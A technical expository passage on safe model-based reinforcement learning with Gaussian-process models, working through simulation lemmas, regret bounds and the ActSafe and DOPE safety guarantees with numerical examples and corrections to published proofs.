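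Vignola and colleagues require γ to grow slowly over the whole state space. They point out that common kernels satisfy this if a bounded, Lipschitz continuous feature map ψ first transforms the inputs, giving the kernel k(ψ(z), ψ(z′)). For example, ψ could replace the cart's position p with tanh(p), which always lies between −1 and 1. The GP's inputs then stay in a bounded region however far the cart travels.

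In return, the unknown part of the dynamics has to level off far from the centre. Positions 3 and 10 become 0.995 and 1.000. If the other inputs are equal, the squared-exponential kernel k = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/ℓ²) with ℓ = 1 is nearly 1 for this pair, and with B = 2 the unknown part can differ between the two positions by at most B·√(2 − 2k) ≈ 0.014. The cart can still coast without limit if the prior model describes that motion.

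## How does model uncertainty limit the error in predicted cost and reward?

An agent certifies a policy by its predicted cost over a whole episode, but the confidence set bounds the error of only one predicted step. Any two models in the set predict next states that differ by at most 2β_n‖σ_n‖, where ‖σ_n‖ is the norm of the vector of posterior standard deviations, one for each state coordinate. A simulation lemma converts this one-step bound into a bound on the difference in total cost or reward.

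### Replacing the model one step at a time

Let π be a policy, f* the true dynamics and f any model in the confidence set. Let V_t(s) be the expected cost of π from step t to the end of the episode if the system is in state s at step t and follows f. No cost follows the last step, so V_T = 0.

Now imagine runs in which the first t moves follow f* and the others follow f. For t = 0 their expected cost is J_c(π, f), and for t = T it is J_c(π, f*). Going from t to t + 1 changes a single move: the next state becomes f*(z_t) + w instead of f(z_t) + w, and f governs everything after it. Adding up the T changes gives

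J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, f) = E Σ [ E V_{t+1}(f*(z_t) + w) − E V_{t+1}(f(z_t) + w) ], where the sum runs over t from 0 to T − 1.

The outer expectation averages over runs of the real system, and the inner ones average over the noise in a single step. The identity is exact, and swapping f and f* gives a second version with runs simulated in the model. The first version suits proofs about learning, because the agent collects its data in real runs, while the second suits certification, because the agent can simulate the model before it runs the policy.

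### How noise blurs small errors

Each bracket compares the averages of the same function over two Gaussians with equal noise, whose means are Δ = ‖f*(z_t) − f(z_t)‖ apart. Suppose any position beyond 0.5 leads to a later cost of 10, and any other position to none. The true system sends the cart to 0.501 plus noise, while the model predicts 0.499 plus noise. Without noise, this error of 0.002 would change the cost by 10. With σ_w = 0.1, the cart lands beyond 0.5 with probability 50.4% in the true system and 49.6% in the model, so the expected costs differ by only 0.08.

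Kakade and colleagues prove a general inequality of this kind. For any function g that is never negative and any two centres m_1 and m_2,

E g(m_1 + w) − E g(m_2 + w) ≤ min{Δ/σ_w, 1}·√(E g(m_1 + w)²).

The proof writes the left-hand side as an average of g × (1 − the ratio of the two densities) and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This leaves the chi-squared distance between the Gaussians, exp(Δ²/σ_w²) − 1. The lemma for this distance has 2σ_w² in the exponent's denominator, but its proof gives σ_w². With the correct exponent, the argument yields 1.2Δ/σ_w instead of Δ/σ_w. The inequality is still true as stated, because g is never negative, so only points where the first density exceeds the second can increase the difference. Ignoring all other points before applying Cauchy–Schwarz recovers the constant of 1.

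If g also has a maximum G, the overlap of the two Gaussians gives a sharper bound of G·Δ/(σ_w√(2π)), or about 0.4·G·Δ/σ_w.

### The lemma in numbers

Let C_max be the largest possible cost of one step, so that V_{t+1} never exceeds T·C_max. As and colleagues combine this with the Gaussian inequality and obtain

|J_c(π, f) − J_c(π, f*)| ≤ T·C_max·E Σ (1 + √d_x)·β_n‖σ_n(z_t)‖/σ_w,

where d_x is the number of state coordinates. They take the factor 1 + √d_x from the earlier work of Sukhija and colleagues. The definition of the confidence set already gives a factor of 2, which is smaller whenever d_x is above 1.

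Consider a system with T = 10, C_max = 1, d_x = 2, β_n = 3, σ_w = 0.1, and ‖σ_n‖ = 0.01 at every step. Each step contributes 2.41·3·0.01/0.1 ≈ 0.72 to the sum, so the bound is about 72. This bound is useless because the total cost can't exceed 10. To guarantee an error of at most 1, ‖σ_n‖ must fall to about 0.00014. If the inputs along the run are unrelated, that takes about a million measurements at each input.

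The bound falls from 72 to 10.8 if we use the factor 2 and the constant 0.4 from the overlap, and count only the T − 1 − t costs that can follow step t. An error of at most 1 then requires ‖σ_n‖ of about 0.0009, or 23,000 measurements at each input.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon, and in some systems the error does too. Suppose the model leaves out a 0.1% chance at each step that the pole breaks, after which every step costs 1. Doubling a short horizon roughly doubles both the chance of a break and the average number of steps left after it, so the error roughly quadruples.

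### Why less noise makes the bound worse

With less noise, the two Gaussians overlap less. In the example with the mark at 0.5, if σ_w is 0.001, the probabilities of crossing become 84% and 16%, and the expected costs differ by 6.8 instead of 0.08. Cutting σ_w from 0.1 to 0.01 while ‖σ_n‖ stays at 0.01 raises the lemma's bound from 72 to 724.

But less noise also speeds up learning. In the two-coordinate example, 200 measurements at an input give ‖σ_n‖ = 0.01 when σ_w = 0.1, and 0.001 when σ_w = 0.01. The ratio ‖σ_n‖/σ_w is 0.1 in both cases, so the bound stays at 72 if β_n is also the same. This is why the regret bound of Kakade and colleagues depends only logarithmically on the noise variance.

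Low noise remains a problem for errors that don't shrink with more data, such as those of an approximate GP. The argument also requires noise in every coordinate. If noise disturbs the cart's velocity but not its position, it doesn't mask an error in the predicted position during that step.

### A smaller error for cheaper policies

The lemma of As and colleagues uses the largest conceivable cost, even for a policy that rarely incurs any. Kakade and colleagues replace it with M, the mean square of the policy's total cost on the real system:

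J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, f) ≤ √(T·M)·√(E Σ min{Δ_t²/σ_w², 1}).

Δ_t is the gap between the two predictions at step t, which in the example is at most 2·3·0.01 = 0.06. If every run has a cost of 10, then M = 100 and the bound is 60. If M = 1, the bound is 6.

The difficulty in the proof is that V_{t+1}, the remaining cost predicted by the model, could be far larger than the real remaining cost. The proof therefore stops the comparison at the first step where the predicted remaining cost is at least as large as the real one. Before that step, the prediction is smaller than the real remaining cost, so M bounds it. After that step, the rest of the run can't add to the amount by which the real cost exceeds the predicted cost. The result doesn't require a bound on the cost of each step, so it also covers costs such as the squared distance from a target.

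M depends on the unknown system, which is a drawback for certification because the agent would still need a bound on M before it could compute the error.

### When small errors grow

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* uses a different argument, which allows any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Its proof assumes that the dynamics, policy, reward and σ_n are Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps like the one at the mark.

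Imagine the real system and the model running side by side with the same noise, and let e_t be the distance between their states. They start together, so e_0 = 0. In each move, the existing distance grows by at most a factor L, the Lipschitz constant of the system under the policy, and the model error adds at most 2β_n‖σ_n‖. If ‖σ_n‖ is the same everywhere, then

e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + 2β_n‖σ_n‖.

If a difference of e_t between the states changes the cost of a step by at most e_t, the expected total costs differ by at most E Σ e_t. The table compares the bounds for the earlier system.

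| | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total cost | 10 | 100 |
| Gaussian bound of As and colleagues | 72 | 7,240 |
| Sharpened Gaussian bound | 10.8 | 1,190 |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 0.9 | 2.1 | 54 |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 1 | 2.7 | 297 |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 1.5 | 12.4 | about 10¹⁷ |

If the policy pulls nearby states together, as a good balancing controller does, the Lipschitz bound is much tighter than the Gaussian bound and doesn't depend on σ_w. If the system pushes nearby states apart, the Lipschitz bound grows exponentially with the horizon, while the Gaussian bound grows only quadratically.

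The table flatters the Lipschitz bound, because in practice ‖σ_n‖ varies from place to place. A regret proof needs ‖σ_n‖ at the states the real system visits, since data reduce it there, but the model's run passes through other states. Curi and colleagues account for the difference by using L + 2β_n·L_σ·√(1 + L_π²) as the growth factor, where L_σ and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of σ_n and the policy. (The paper prints L_π without the square.)

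With a squared-exponential kernel of length 1 and two state coordinates, L_σ can be close to 2. Even for a policy with L_π = 0, the growth factor then rises from 0.9 to 12.9, and the bound for T = 10 rises from 2.1 to about 54 million. An agent that plans only with models whose Lipschitz constant is at most L can avoid the extra term, but it has to know L in advance, which Curi and colleagues call restrictive and impractical.

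Vignola and colleagues consider the same choice and keep the assumption of Gaussian noise. They note that Lipschitz assumptions would let them drop it, but that the number of episodes would then grow exponentially with the horizon.

### A penalty instead of the worst model

To certify a policy π, the agent needs the largest J_c(π, f) over all models f in the confidence set. Searching the whole set is generally intractable, but the simulation lemma gives an upper bound on this maximum that requires simulating only the mean prediction μ_n.

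Apply the second version of the identity, with μ_n as the system that generates the runs and V_{t+1} as the remaining cost under f. Every f in the set lies within β_n‖σ_n‖ of μ_n, so this comparison doesn't need the factor 2. The Gaussian inequality then gives

J_c(π, f) ≤ E Σ [ c(z_t) + λ‖σ_n(z_t)‖ ], with λ = T·C_max·β_n/σ_w,

where the expectation averages over runs simulated with μ_n. The right-hand side doesn't contain f, so it holds for the worst model as well. It is an ordinary expected cost, which standard reinforcement-learning methods can estimate and minimise.

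In the example, λ = 10·1·3/0.1 = 300. A step with ‖σ_n‖ = 0.01 adds a penalty of 3, so ten such steps add 30 to the predicted cost. With a budget of 0.75, even a policy with a predicted cost of zero passes only if ‖σ_n‖ averages at most 0.00025 over its run. A search for the worst model would never return a cost above 10, so the penalty may reject policies that the search would certify.

Wendl and colleagues use this penalty to decide when an agent should fall back on its cautious policy. In their setting a run has no fixed end, and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by α^t, where the discount factor α is below 1. The cost from the next step onward is then at most C_max/(1 − α), and discounting it by one step multiplies this bound by α. The same derivation gives λ = C_max·[α/(1 − α)]·β_n/σ_w, with α/(1 − α) in place of the horizon.

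Their formula also contains the factor 1 + √d_x. It uses the confidence width of the last episode, so one λ works for every episode, and it replaces C_max with the kernel's upper limit if that is larger. For α = 0.99 and the other numbers from the example, λ ≈ 7,170. The factor 1 + √d_x is unnecessary for the comparison with μ_n, and without it λ would be 2,970.

### Regret without a safety constraint

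The simulation lemma works for rewards in the same way, and it was a central tool in the 2020 regret bounds for agents without a safety constraint. Before each episode, such an agent picks the policy π_n and the model f_n in the confidence set that together promise the highest reward. If the set contains f*, this promise is at least as high as the best achievable reward, so

J_r(π*, f*) − J_r(π_n, f*) ≤ J_r(π_n, f_n) − J_r(π_n, f*).

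The right-hand side compares two models under a single policy. The simulation lemma bounds it by the uncertainty along the agent's real runs, and the worst-step bound for episodes limits the total of that uncertainty. With rewards of at most R_max per step, the expected cumulative regret is then at most of order

T²·R_max·(β_N/σ_w)·√(d_x·N·γ_N),

as long as the confidence sets are calibrated. Since β_N grows like the square root of the information gain, regret grows roughly like the information gain times √N.

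Kakade and colleagues prove a more refined version for an agent that minimises cost. Let M_max be the largest mean square total cost of any policy, and let γ be the information gain from all NT steps, in their definition. Their expected regret is at most

20·√(γ·(γ + d_x + ln N + T))·√(M_max·T·N).

If the dynamics are linear in D known features, step costs lie between 0 and 1, and D + d_x is at least T, this regret bound grows like √(D(D + d_x)·T³·N), up to logarithmic factors. A better bound holds for systems in which the spread of each policy's total cost is at most a fixed multiple of its average. Its leading term is proportional to the cost of the best policy, so an agent that can eventually keep the cost low also has low regret.

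The bound of Curi and colleagues has the same √N, but its Lipschitz argument introduces a factor that is exponential in the horizon:

R(N) is at most of order (L_σ·β_N)^T·√(N·T³·S),

where S is the largest possible sum of the frozen variances over N episodes. For a squared-exponential kernel, β_N and S grow only like powers of ln N. The average regret therefore goes to zero for any fixed horizon.

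For the simpler cart with T = 100 and β_N = 7, the factor β_N^T alone is about 10⁸⁴, and √N exceeds it only after about 10¹⁶⁹ episodes. By contrast, the bound of Kakade and colleagues, for costs between 0 and 1, falls below the trivial limit of 100 per episode after about 400 million episodes. Neither number predicts how long learning takes in practice.

Kakade and colleagues assume a solver for the joint search over policies and models, because the problem is NP-hard in general. Their experiments use a form of posterior sampling instead. With the best setting, the agent always reached the goal in a simulated maze within 50 episodes, first succeeding after 25 on average. A random walk and a model-based agent without deliberate exploration never reached it.

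Curi and colleagues make the search practical by writing every model in the confidence set as

f(z) = μ_n(z) + β_n·σ_n(z)·η(z),

where η(z) gives each coordinate a number between −1 and 1. The agent treats η as extra controls that exist only in its simulation, one for each state coordinate. Standard planning methods can then choose the real and imaginary controls together, although they may find only an approximate optimum.

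They tested this on a pendulum task that gave a reward only near the upright position and a penalty for using the motor. Without the penalty, every method they compared learned to swing the pendulum up. At the highest penalty, only the optimistic agent did, while an agent that maximised its average predicted reward left the motor off.

Optimism of this kind offers no protection during learning, because the agent may run a policy even if some plausible model predicts a crash.

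## How many episodes does it take to expand a safe set of policies?

In ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, the agent keeps a set of policies that it has certified as safe and uses optimism only to choose among them. ActSafe builds on OpAx, which explores in much the same way but without a safety constraint.

### Exploring for information alone

An OpAx agent has no task while it explores. Sukhija and colleagues designed it to learn the dynamics well enough to solve many different tasks later by planning in its model. Ideally, it would choose the N policies that together yield the most information, but that is a hard planning problem even when the dynamics are known. So before each episode, the agent looks only for the policy that it expects to yield the most information in that episode.

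The information from an episode is half the log-determinant of a matrix that contains the covariance between every pair of visited inputs, which makes it awkward to plan with. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant is at most the product of the diagonal entries, so the information is at most

½ Σ Σ ln(1 + σ²_{n−1,j}(z_t)/σ_w²),

summed over the steps t and the state coordinates j. OpAx maximises the expected value of this sum. Each term depends on a single state and action, so a standard planner can treat it as a reward.

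The sum overstates the information gained from visiting the same input repeatedly. For example, with one state coordinate, σ_w² = 0.1 and ten-step episodes, a policy that visits the same input of variance 1 ten times scores 12.0 but yields only 2.3 units of information. A policy that visits ten unrelated inputs of variance 0.9 scores 11.5, which equals its information gain. OpAx selects the first policy. This does little harm, because after that episode the variance at the repeated input is only 0.01 and the agent moves on to other inputs.

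Since the agent doesn't know f*, it picks the policy and the plausible model that together promise the highest score. For Gaussian noise, Sukhija and colleagues prove that after N episodes the largest variance that any policy can expect to meet during a run is at most of order

β_N·T^(3/2)·√(γ_{NT}/N).

If β_N²·γ_{NT} grows more slowly than N, the uncertainty vanishes in every state that some policy can reach, including states where the system breaks.

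In experiments, OpAx reduced uncertainty about a pendulum faster than random actions did. The optimistic agent of Curi and colleagues explores for one particular reward. OpAx did as well as that agent on the tasks the agent had trained for, and much better on new tasks.

### Adding a budget

ActSafe explores with a slightly different score, the expected total uncertainty

E Σ ‖σ_{n−1}(z_t)‖.

This choice suits the safety constraint because, by the simulation lemma, the error in a policy's predicted cost is at most a constant times this sum. Once no policy in the safe set has a large score, the agent can predict all their costs accurately.

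To decide which policies are safe, the agent uses the pessimistic cost

P_n(π) = max J_c(π, f), where f ranges over M_n,

and M_n contains the models that lie in all the confidence sets so far. It also needs a distance between policies. Let q_t = ‖π(s_t) − π′(s_t)‖ be the difference between the actions that π and π′ would take in state s_t. Then

D(π, π′) = E Σ [ min{L_c·q_t, 2C_max} + T·C_max·min{L_f·q_t/σ_w, 1} ],

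where L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, C_max is the largest cost of one step, and the expectation averages over runs of π′ on the real system.

The agent starts with the seed S_0. After episode n it adds a policy π to its safe set if some policy π′ that is already in the set satisfies

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This rule extends SafeOpt's rule from motor strengths to policies. The pessimistic cost replaces the lower confidence limit, and D replaces the Lipschitz constant times the distance between two settings.

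Suppose T = 10, C_max = L_c = L_f = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and d = 5, and the agent has a policy π′ with a pessimistic cost of 3. If the actions of π and π′ differ by 0.001 in every state, D = 10·(0.001 + 0.1) = 1.01, and the agent may add π. If they differ by 0.1, D = 101. An episode's total cost can't exceed 10, so the agent can never use this rule to certify such a large change in one step.

In each episode, the agent scores every policy in its safe set, again using the most favourable model in M_n for each, and runs the policy with the highest score. This optimism can't endanger the system, because the agent uses it only to rank policies that have already passed the pessimistic test. After a fixed number n* of episodes, the agent stops exploring and picks the policy in its safe set with the highest guaranteed reward. A policy's guaranteed reward is the smallest J_r(π, f) over all f in M_n.

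### Why every episode is safe

The proof first bounds the difference in cost between two policies on the real system by D. It replaces the actions of π′ with those of π one step at a time, starting with the last, much as the simulation lemma replaces the model. Each replacement changes the cost of that step by at most L_c·q_t and moves the mean of the next state by at most L_f·q_t.

The noise blurs this shift just as it blurs a model error, so the expected remaining cost changes by at most T·C_max·min{L_f·q_t/σ_w, 1}. Adding up the T replacements gives

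J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π′, f*) + D(π, π′).

The rest is an induction over episodes. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose that every policy in the safe set is safe before an update, and that the update adds π because of its neighbour π′. If the confidence sets contain f*, then the pessimistic cost of π′ is at least its real cost, and therefore

J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π′, f*) + D(π, π′) ≤ P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

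So π is safe too. The confidence sets contain f* in all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so As and colleagues conclude that, with at least this probability, the agent never runs an unsafe policy.

The safety argument doesn't involve the information gain or the way the agent explores, so an agent that picked policies at random from the safe set would be just as safe. The exploration score affects only how fast the set grows.

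### Why the safe set grows

As with SafeOpt, the theorem compares the agent with an imaginary one that knows every cost to accuracy ε. Let R_0 be the seed S_0. The set R_H contains everything in R_{H−1}, together with every policy π that has a neighbour π′ in R_{H−1} with

J_c(π′, f*) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε.

R_H is the safe set reachable after H expansions. SafeOpt chooses from a finite set of settings, so its expansion must end. There are usually infinitely many policies, so expansion may never end, and we therefore ask how many episodes it takes to reach R_H for a given H.

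Let S be the safe set at some moment, and suppose the agent then runs N more episodes. Let U be the largest expected uncertainty of any policy in S after those episodes. Since variances never rise, U is at most the largest expected uncertainty in S during each episode, averaged over the N episodes. Since the safe set never shrinks, the agent could have chosen the most uncertain policy in S in every episode.

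It may have chosen a different one, because it planned with an optimistic model instead of f*. As in the regret bounds for optimistic agents, the simulation lemma limits the shortfall, here with ‖σ‖ in the role of the reward. The shortfall is at most T·C·β times the expected uncertainty of the policy that the agent ran, where

C = (1 + √d_x)·max{C_max, R_max, σ_0}/σ_w.

So the largest expected uncertainty in the set is at most (1 + TCβ) times the expected uncertainty of the policy the agent ran, where C is the theorem's constant, not the one in the information-gain lemma. The 1 is small compared with TCβ, so As and colleagues drop it.

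It remains to add up the uncertainty of the policies that the agent ran. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the sum of N·T standard deviations into a sum of variances, and the worst-step bound for episodes limits that sum to T·K·γ, with K = d_xσ_0²/ln(1 + σ_0²/σ_w²). The result is

U ≤ T²·C·β·√(Kγ/N).

Next, the agent needs accurate costs. The simulation lemma, now applied to the cost, says that for every policy in the fixed set and every model in M_n, the predicted cost is within T·C·β·U of the real cost. This error is at most ε as soon as

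N ≥ T⁶C⁴·K·γ·β⁴/ε².

If π′ is in the fixed set and π satisfies the condition for a reachable policy, then P_n(π′) is at most J_c(π′, f*) + ε, so P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d. The agent therefore adds π at the next update if it isn't already in the safe set. After N episodes, the safe set contains every policy the imaginary agent could have added in one expansion.

H expansions take H such blocks of episodes. One more block makes the predictions accurate for all policies in R_H, including those that the agent added last. The theorem accordingly sets n* to the smallest number that satisfies

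n*/(γ·β⁴) ≥ (H + 1)·T⁶C⁴·K/ε²,

with γ and β taken at n*. From then on, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that the agent picks earns a reward within ε of the best policy in R_H. To see why, let π* be that best policy. Its guaranteed reward is at most ε below its real reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest guaranteed reward in a set that contains π*, and the real reward of its choice is at least as high as the guaranteed one.

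The last step of the printed proof is wrong. It replaces the information gain at a later episode with its smaller value at n*, which makes a quotient larger, not smaller as stated, because the information gain is in the denominator. The theorem still holds if one divides the n* episodes into H + 1 equal blocks from the start. No block then extends beyond n*, so γ and β never exceed their values at n*, and each block is long enough for one expansion. Rounding the blocks to whole episodes adds at most H + 1 episodes.

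### Where the sixth power comes from

The bound on the cost error is a product of four factors, and solving for N squares each of them.

| Step in the proof | Factor in the cost error | Factor in n* |
|---|---|---|
| Real uncertainty against the optimistic plan | TCβ | T²C²β² |
| From uncertainty to cost | TCβ | T²C²β² |
| From standard deviations to variances, averaged over N episodes | √(T/N) | T |
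| Total variance over whole episodes | √(TKγ) | TKγ |
| H expansions and a final block | – | H + 1 |

The fourth powers of C and β arise because the proof uses the simulation lemma twice. The agent doesn't know the system, so it has trouble predicting both the cost of a policy and where the policy will encounter uncertainty. If the agent could identify the most uncertain safe policy without error, the first row would disappear and n* would contain only T⁴C²β²γ.

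A guarantee is possible without the optimistic planner, which Sukhija and colleagues describe as crucial for theirs, but it requires more episodes. Suppose the agent plans its exploration with the mean prediction μ_n. The real uncertainty of any policy is then at most 1 + TCβ times its uncertainty in the model, and its uncertainty in the model is at most 1 + TCβ times its real uncertainty. Applying the first bound to the most uncertain policy and the second to the policy that the agent runs gives a factor of (1 + TCβ)², compared with 1 + TCβ under optimism. The required number of episodes grows by a further factor of about T²C²β², but the agent no longer has to search over policies and models together. In the pendulum experiment with GPs, planning with the mean prediction also worked well.

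With the standard confidence width, n* exists only if γ³ grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A Matérn kernel satisfies this condition if its smoothness ν exceeds the number of inputs m.

### How large the number is

In one example, T = 10, there are two state coordinates and one expansion, σ_w = 0.1, ε = 1, and the other constants (C_max, R_max and σ_0) equal 1. The accuracy ε is then a tenth of the largest possible cost.

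The statement of the theorem defines C without dividing by σ_w. That gives C ≈ 2.41 and C⁴ ≈ 34. With K = 2/ln 101 ≈ 0.43, the requirement is

n*/(γβ⁴) ≥ 2·10⁶·34·0.43 ≈ 3×10⁷.

In the appendix, As and colleagues redefine C partway through the proof, dividing it by σ_w. This makes C equal to 24.1 and C⁴ 10,000 times larger, which raises the requirement to 3×10¹¹. The proof supports this larger requirement, because both uses of the simulation lemma divide the model error by σ_w. In general, the requirement stated in the theorem is too small by a factor of σ_w⁻⁴ when σ_w is below 1.

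Two smaller corrections together multiply the number in the example by a further factor of 4. First, the exploration score of a step can be as large as √d_x·σ_0, but C allows only for σ_0. Second, if the information gain includes the usual factor of ½, K must be multiplied by 2.

These figures still exclude γ and β. Suppose the kernel is linear, with three inputs (two for the state and one for the action), no input is longer than 1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. With Vignola and colleagues' confidence width and the appendix's C, the condition holds after about 6×10¹⁷ episodes, when γ is about 67 and β is about 13. At one episode per second, that would take 19 billion years. With the C from the theorem's statement, it would take about 3×10¹³ episodes, or a million years at the same rate.

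Sharper inequalities help, but not enough. The proof can use the factor 2 in place of 1 + √d_x, take the constant 0.4 from the overlap of two Gaussians, and count only the steps that remain in the episode. With the two corrections included, these changes lower the requirement for the example from 3×10¹¹ to about 1.6×10⁹, provided the agent has to reduce its uncertainty only once for all expansions. With the linear kernel, meeting this requirement takes roughly 2×10¹⁵ episodes. In their experiments with GPs, As and colleagues let the agent explore for ten episodes.

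The theorem proves that a finite number of episodes is enough and shows how the bound depends on the horizon, the noise and the kernel. It doesn't help decide how long a particular agent should explore.

### Paying once for all expansions

The factor H + 1 can become large because realistic expansions need many steps. In the example with d = 5, suppose the seed policy's real cost is 3. With ε = 1, one expansion can reach only policies with D ≤ 1, whose actions differ from the seed's by at most 0.001 if the difference is the same in every state. To change the actions by 0.5, the agent needs about 500 expansions, even if the real cost stays at 3. The theorem then requires about 250 times as many episodes as for H = 1.

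Like SafeOpt's proof, this one applies the bound on the total variance afresh for every expansion. A different count avoids the waste.

Before each episode, the agent computes W, the expected uncertainty of its optimistic plan. No policy in the safe set has a larger expected uncertainty on the real system. If T·C·β·W ≤ ε, the cost of every policy in the set is already known to within ε, and the set completes an expansion at the next update.

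If W is larger than that, the policy that the agent runs must have a real expected uncertainty of at least about ε/(TCβ)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its expected variances then add up to at least ε²/(T·(TCβ)⁴). The total available for all episodes is T·K·γ. Hence at most

T⁶C⁴·K·γ·β⁴/ε²

episodes can be of this kind, however many expansions take place. (As in the original proof, this leaves out the correction for passing from actual to expected runs.) Adding the H + 1 episodes in which W is small gives the full count. H is now an extra term instead of a multiplier, so 500 expansions cost hardly more than one.

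Because the agent can compute W, it can also use this count to stop exploring early, after H + 1 episodes in which T·C·β·W was at most ε. This may happen long before n* if the system is easier to learn than the worst case.

### Can the agent compute its safe set?

The rule for adding policies contains D, an average over runs of π′ on the real system. The agent doesn't know that system, so it can't evaluate the rule. This would be true even in a small finite space, though As and colleagues call the rule difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces.

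One of at least two ways to repair the definition is to replace q_t with the largest difference between the two policies' actions in any state. This requires no knowledge of the dynamics, and the theorem still holds if the reachable set uses the same distance. However, two policies then count as far apart even if they differ greatly only in a few states that π′ hardly ever visits.

Alternatively, the agent could take the largest value of D over all models in M_n, as it does for the cost. Safety is again unaffected, because this value is never below the real D. But the agent must now learn D as well as the cost. A single step contributes up to (T + 2)·C_max to D and at most C_max to the cost, so the simulation lemma's error bound is T + 2 times as large for D as for the cost. In the example, getting the bound for D below ε would take 12² = 144 times as many episodes.

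For their practical algorithm, As and colleagues avoid D altogether. The agent considers every policy π that satisfies

max J_c(π, f) ≤ d, where f ranges over the latest confidence set.

They state that this practical set is contained in the theoretical safe set and is therefore safe, but the definitions don't support the containment. Suppose the agent already knows the dynamics perfectly and its seed is a single policy. The practical set then contains every safe policy. After one update, the theoretical set contains only policies close to the seed, because the theoretical rule can't certify a policy by its own predicted cost. In the example, a difference of 0.1 in every action is already far too large for a policy to be included.

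If the latest confidence set contains f*, a policy's largest predicted cost is at least its real cost, so no policy in the practical set can exceed the budget. This argument is simpler because it requires neither a neighbour nor a Lipschitz constant.

Under slightly different definitions, the inclusion even holds in the opposite direction. Let M_n contain only models with Lipschitz constant L_f, and let the rule use the largest D over these models. Since D bounds the difference in cost between two policies under any such model,

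P_n(π) ≤ P_n(π′) + max D(π, π′) ≤ d

for every policy π that the rule adds. The agent could have certified π directly.

The seed policies are an exception because they are known to be safe without proof from the model. If the first confidence set is wide, the worst-case cost of every policy may exceed d, which would leave the practical set empty even though the agent has a safe policy it could run. An agent that certifies policies directly should therefore keep the seed policies as well.

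The proof that the set expands doesn't automatically apply to the practical algorithm, because it bounds the uncertainty of policies in the theoretical set and the practical algorithm explores a different set. The same argument would work with the restriction to Lipschitz models, the larger distance, and the seed always included. The agent would then explore all the policies that the rule certifies, along with any that are certified directly.

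### What the best reachable policy can miss

The theorem guarantees a reward close to the best in R_H, but policies outside R_H can be much better. Every policy that an expansion adds has a real cost of at most d − ε, because D already covers the difference in cost from its neighbour. The agent therefore can't reach a policy that uses the full budget unless that policy is in the seed. For the cart with its budget of 0.75, an accuracy of ε = 1 would rule out every expansion, since costs can't be negative. With ε = 0.25, the agent could reach policies with a cost of up to 0.5, but n* would be at least 16 times as large as for ε = 1.

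The same ε also measures the shortfall in reward. A designer who would accept a rough solution but wants to use most of the budget still needs as many episodes as the smaller of the two accuracies requires. Lowering ε also enlarges R_H, so the agent's reward is compared with that of a better policy.

The expansions must also form a chain of safe policies. Suppose a vigorous controller swings the pole up quickly and stays between the marks, and a gentle one hardly moves the cart. A controller halfway between them might build momentum without getting the pole up, and run past the marks in every attempt. The agent can't skip such controllers, because each expansion changes the actions only slightly. It may be able to go around them, since policies can differ in many ways other than vigour. Whether it can depends on the system and on the policies the designer allows.

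Finally, the guarantee covers only the policy the agent picks at the end. The exploration score ignores the reward, so the agent may spend many episodes learning about safe motions that are useless for the task, and may return to a useful policy only after all n* episodes. Wendl and colleagues object to guarantees on simple regret for this reason. In the linear-kernel example, the agent could collect no reward for 6×10¹⁷ episodes without contradicting the theorem.

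## Can an agent earn reward while its safe set is still growing?

ActSafe ignores the reward while it explores, which can make its cumulative regret large.

Leaving out constants, ActSafe explores for γ³/ε² episodes and then runs a policy that falls short by at most ε per episode. If exploration earns nothing, the cumulative regret over N episodes is of order γ³/ε² + εN. A designer who knows N in advance can choose the ε that minimizes this sum, about γ/N^(1/3), which gives regret of order γN^(2/3). Agents without a safety constraint achieve regret of order √N, apart from the information gain. Over a million episodes, N^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √N.

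### Counting visits in a finite system

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) prove in *DOPE* that a safe agent can also achieve √N regret if the system has a finite number of states, S, and actions, A. The reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a baseline policy π_b whose expected cost d_b it knows to be below the budget d.

In such a system the agent doesn't need a kernel. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode. After n visits, let p be the observed frequency of some next state. With high probability, the true chance of that next state lies within

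√(4p(1 − p)L/n) + 14L/(3n)

of p, where L = ln(2SATN/δ). With p = 0.5 and L = 16.5, this width is 0.21 after 1,000 visits and 0.014 after 100,000.

Let b(s, a) be the sum of these widths over all next states. Before each episode, DOPE looks for a policy and a plausible model that together promise the highest reward, under two changes. It adds a penalty of T·b(s, a) to the cost of every step, and a bonus of T/(d − d_b) times that penalty to the reward. The policy must keep the penalised cost within d. (Bura and colleagues also treat costs and rewards as unknown, which adds smaller terms of the same kind.)

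The penalty makes the policy safe even though the agent chose the model for its high reward. The transition probabilities at (s, a) in the chosen model and the real system are each within b(s, a) of the observed frequencies, so they differ by at most 2b(s, a), summed over next states. The remaining cost is between 0 and T, so replacing one transition changes its expected value by at most T·b(s, a), which is the penalty. Replacing all transitions one at a time, as in the simulation lemma, shows that the real cost is at most the penalised cost.

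The optimal policy may already use the whole budget, in which case it can fail the penalised test. The agent can still pass by mixing the optimal policy with the baseline, which leaves d − d_b of the budget unused. The larger the optimal policy's penalty, the more often the agent must play the baseline instead, losing at most T in reward each time. The bonus is just large enough to make up for this loss, so the best penalised plan's predicted reward, including the bonus, is always at least the optimal reward.

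It remains to add up the bonuses. An action that the agent has taken n times in the same state, at the same step of the episode, contributes at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n to the sum of the factors 1/√n. Over all SA pairs and T steps, these sums total at most 2T√(SAN). Adding the widths over S next states contributes another √S, the penalty a factor T, and the bonus a factor T/(d − d_b). The result is the regret bound of Bura and colleagues, apart from constants and logarithms:

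R(N) ≤ S·T³·√(AN)/(d − d_b).

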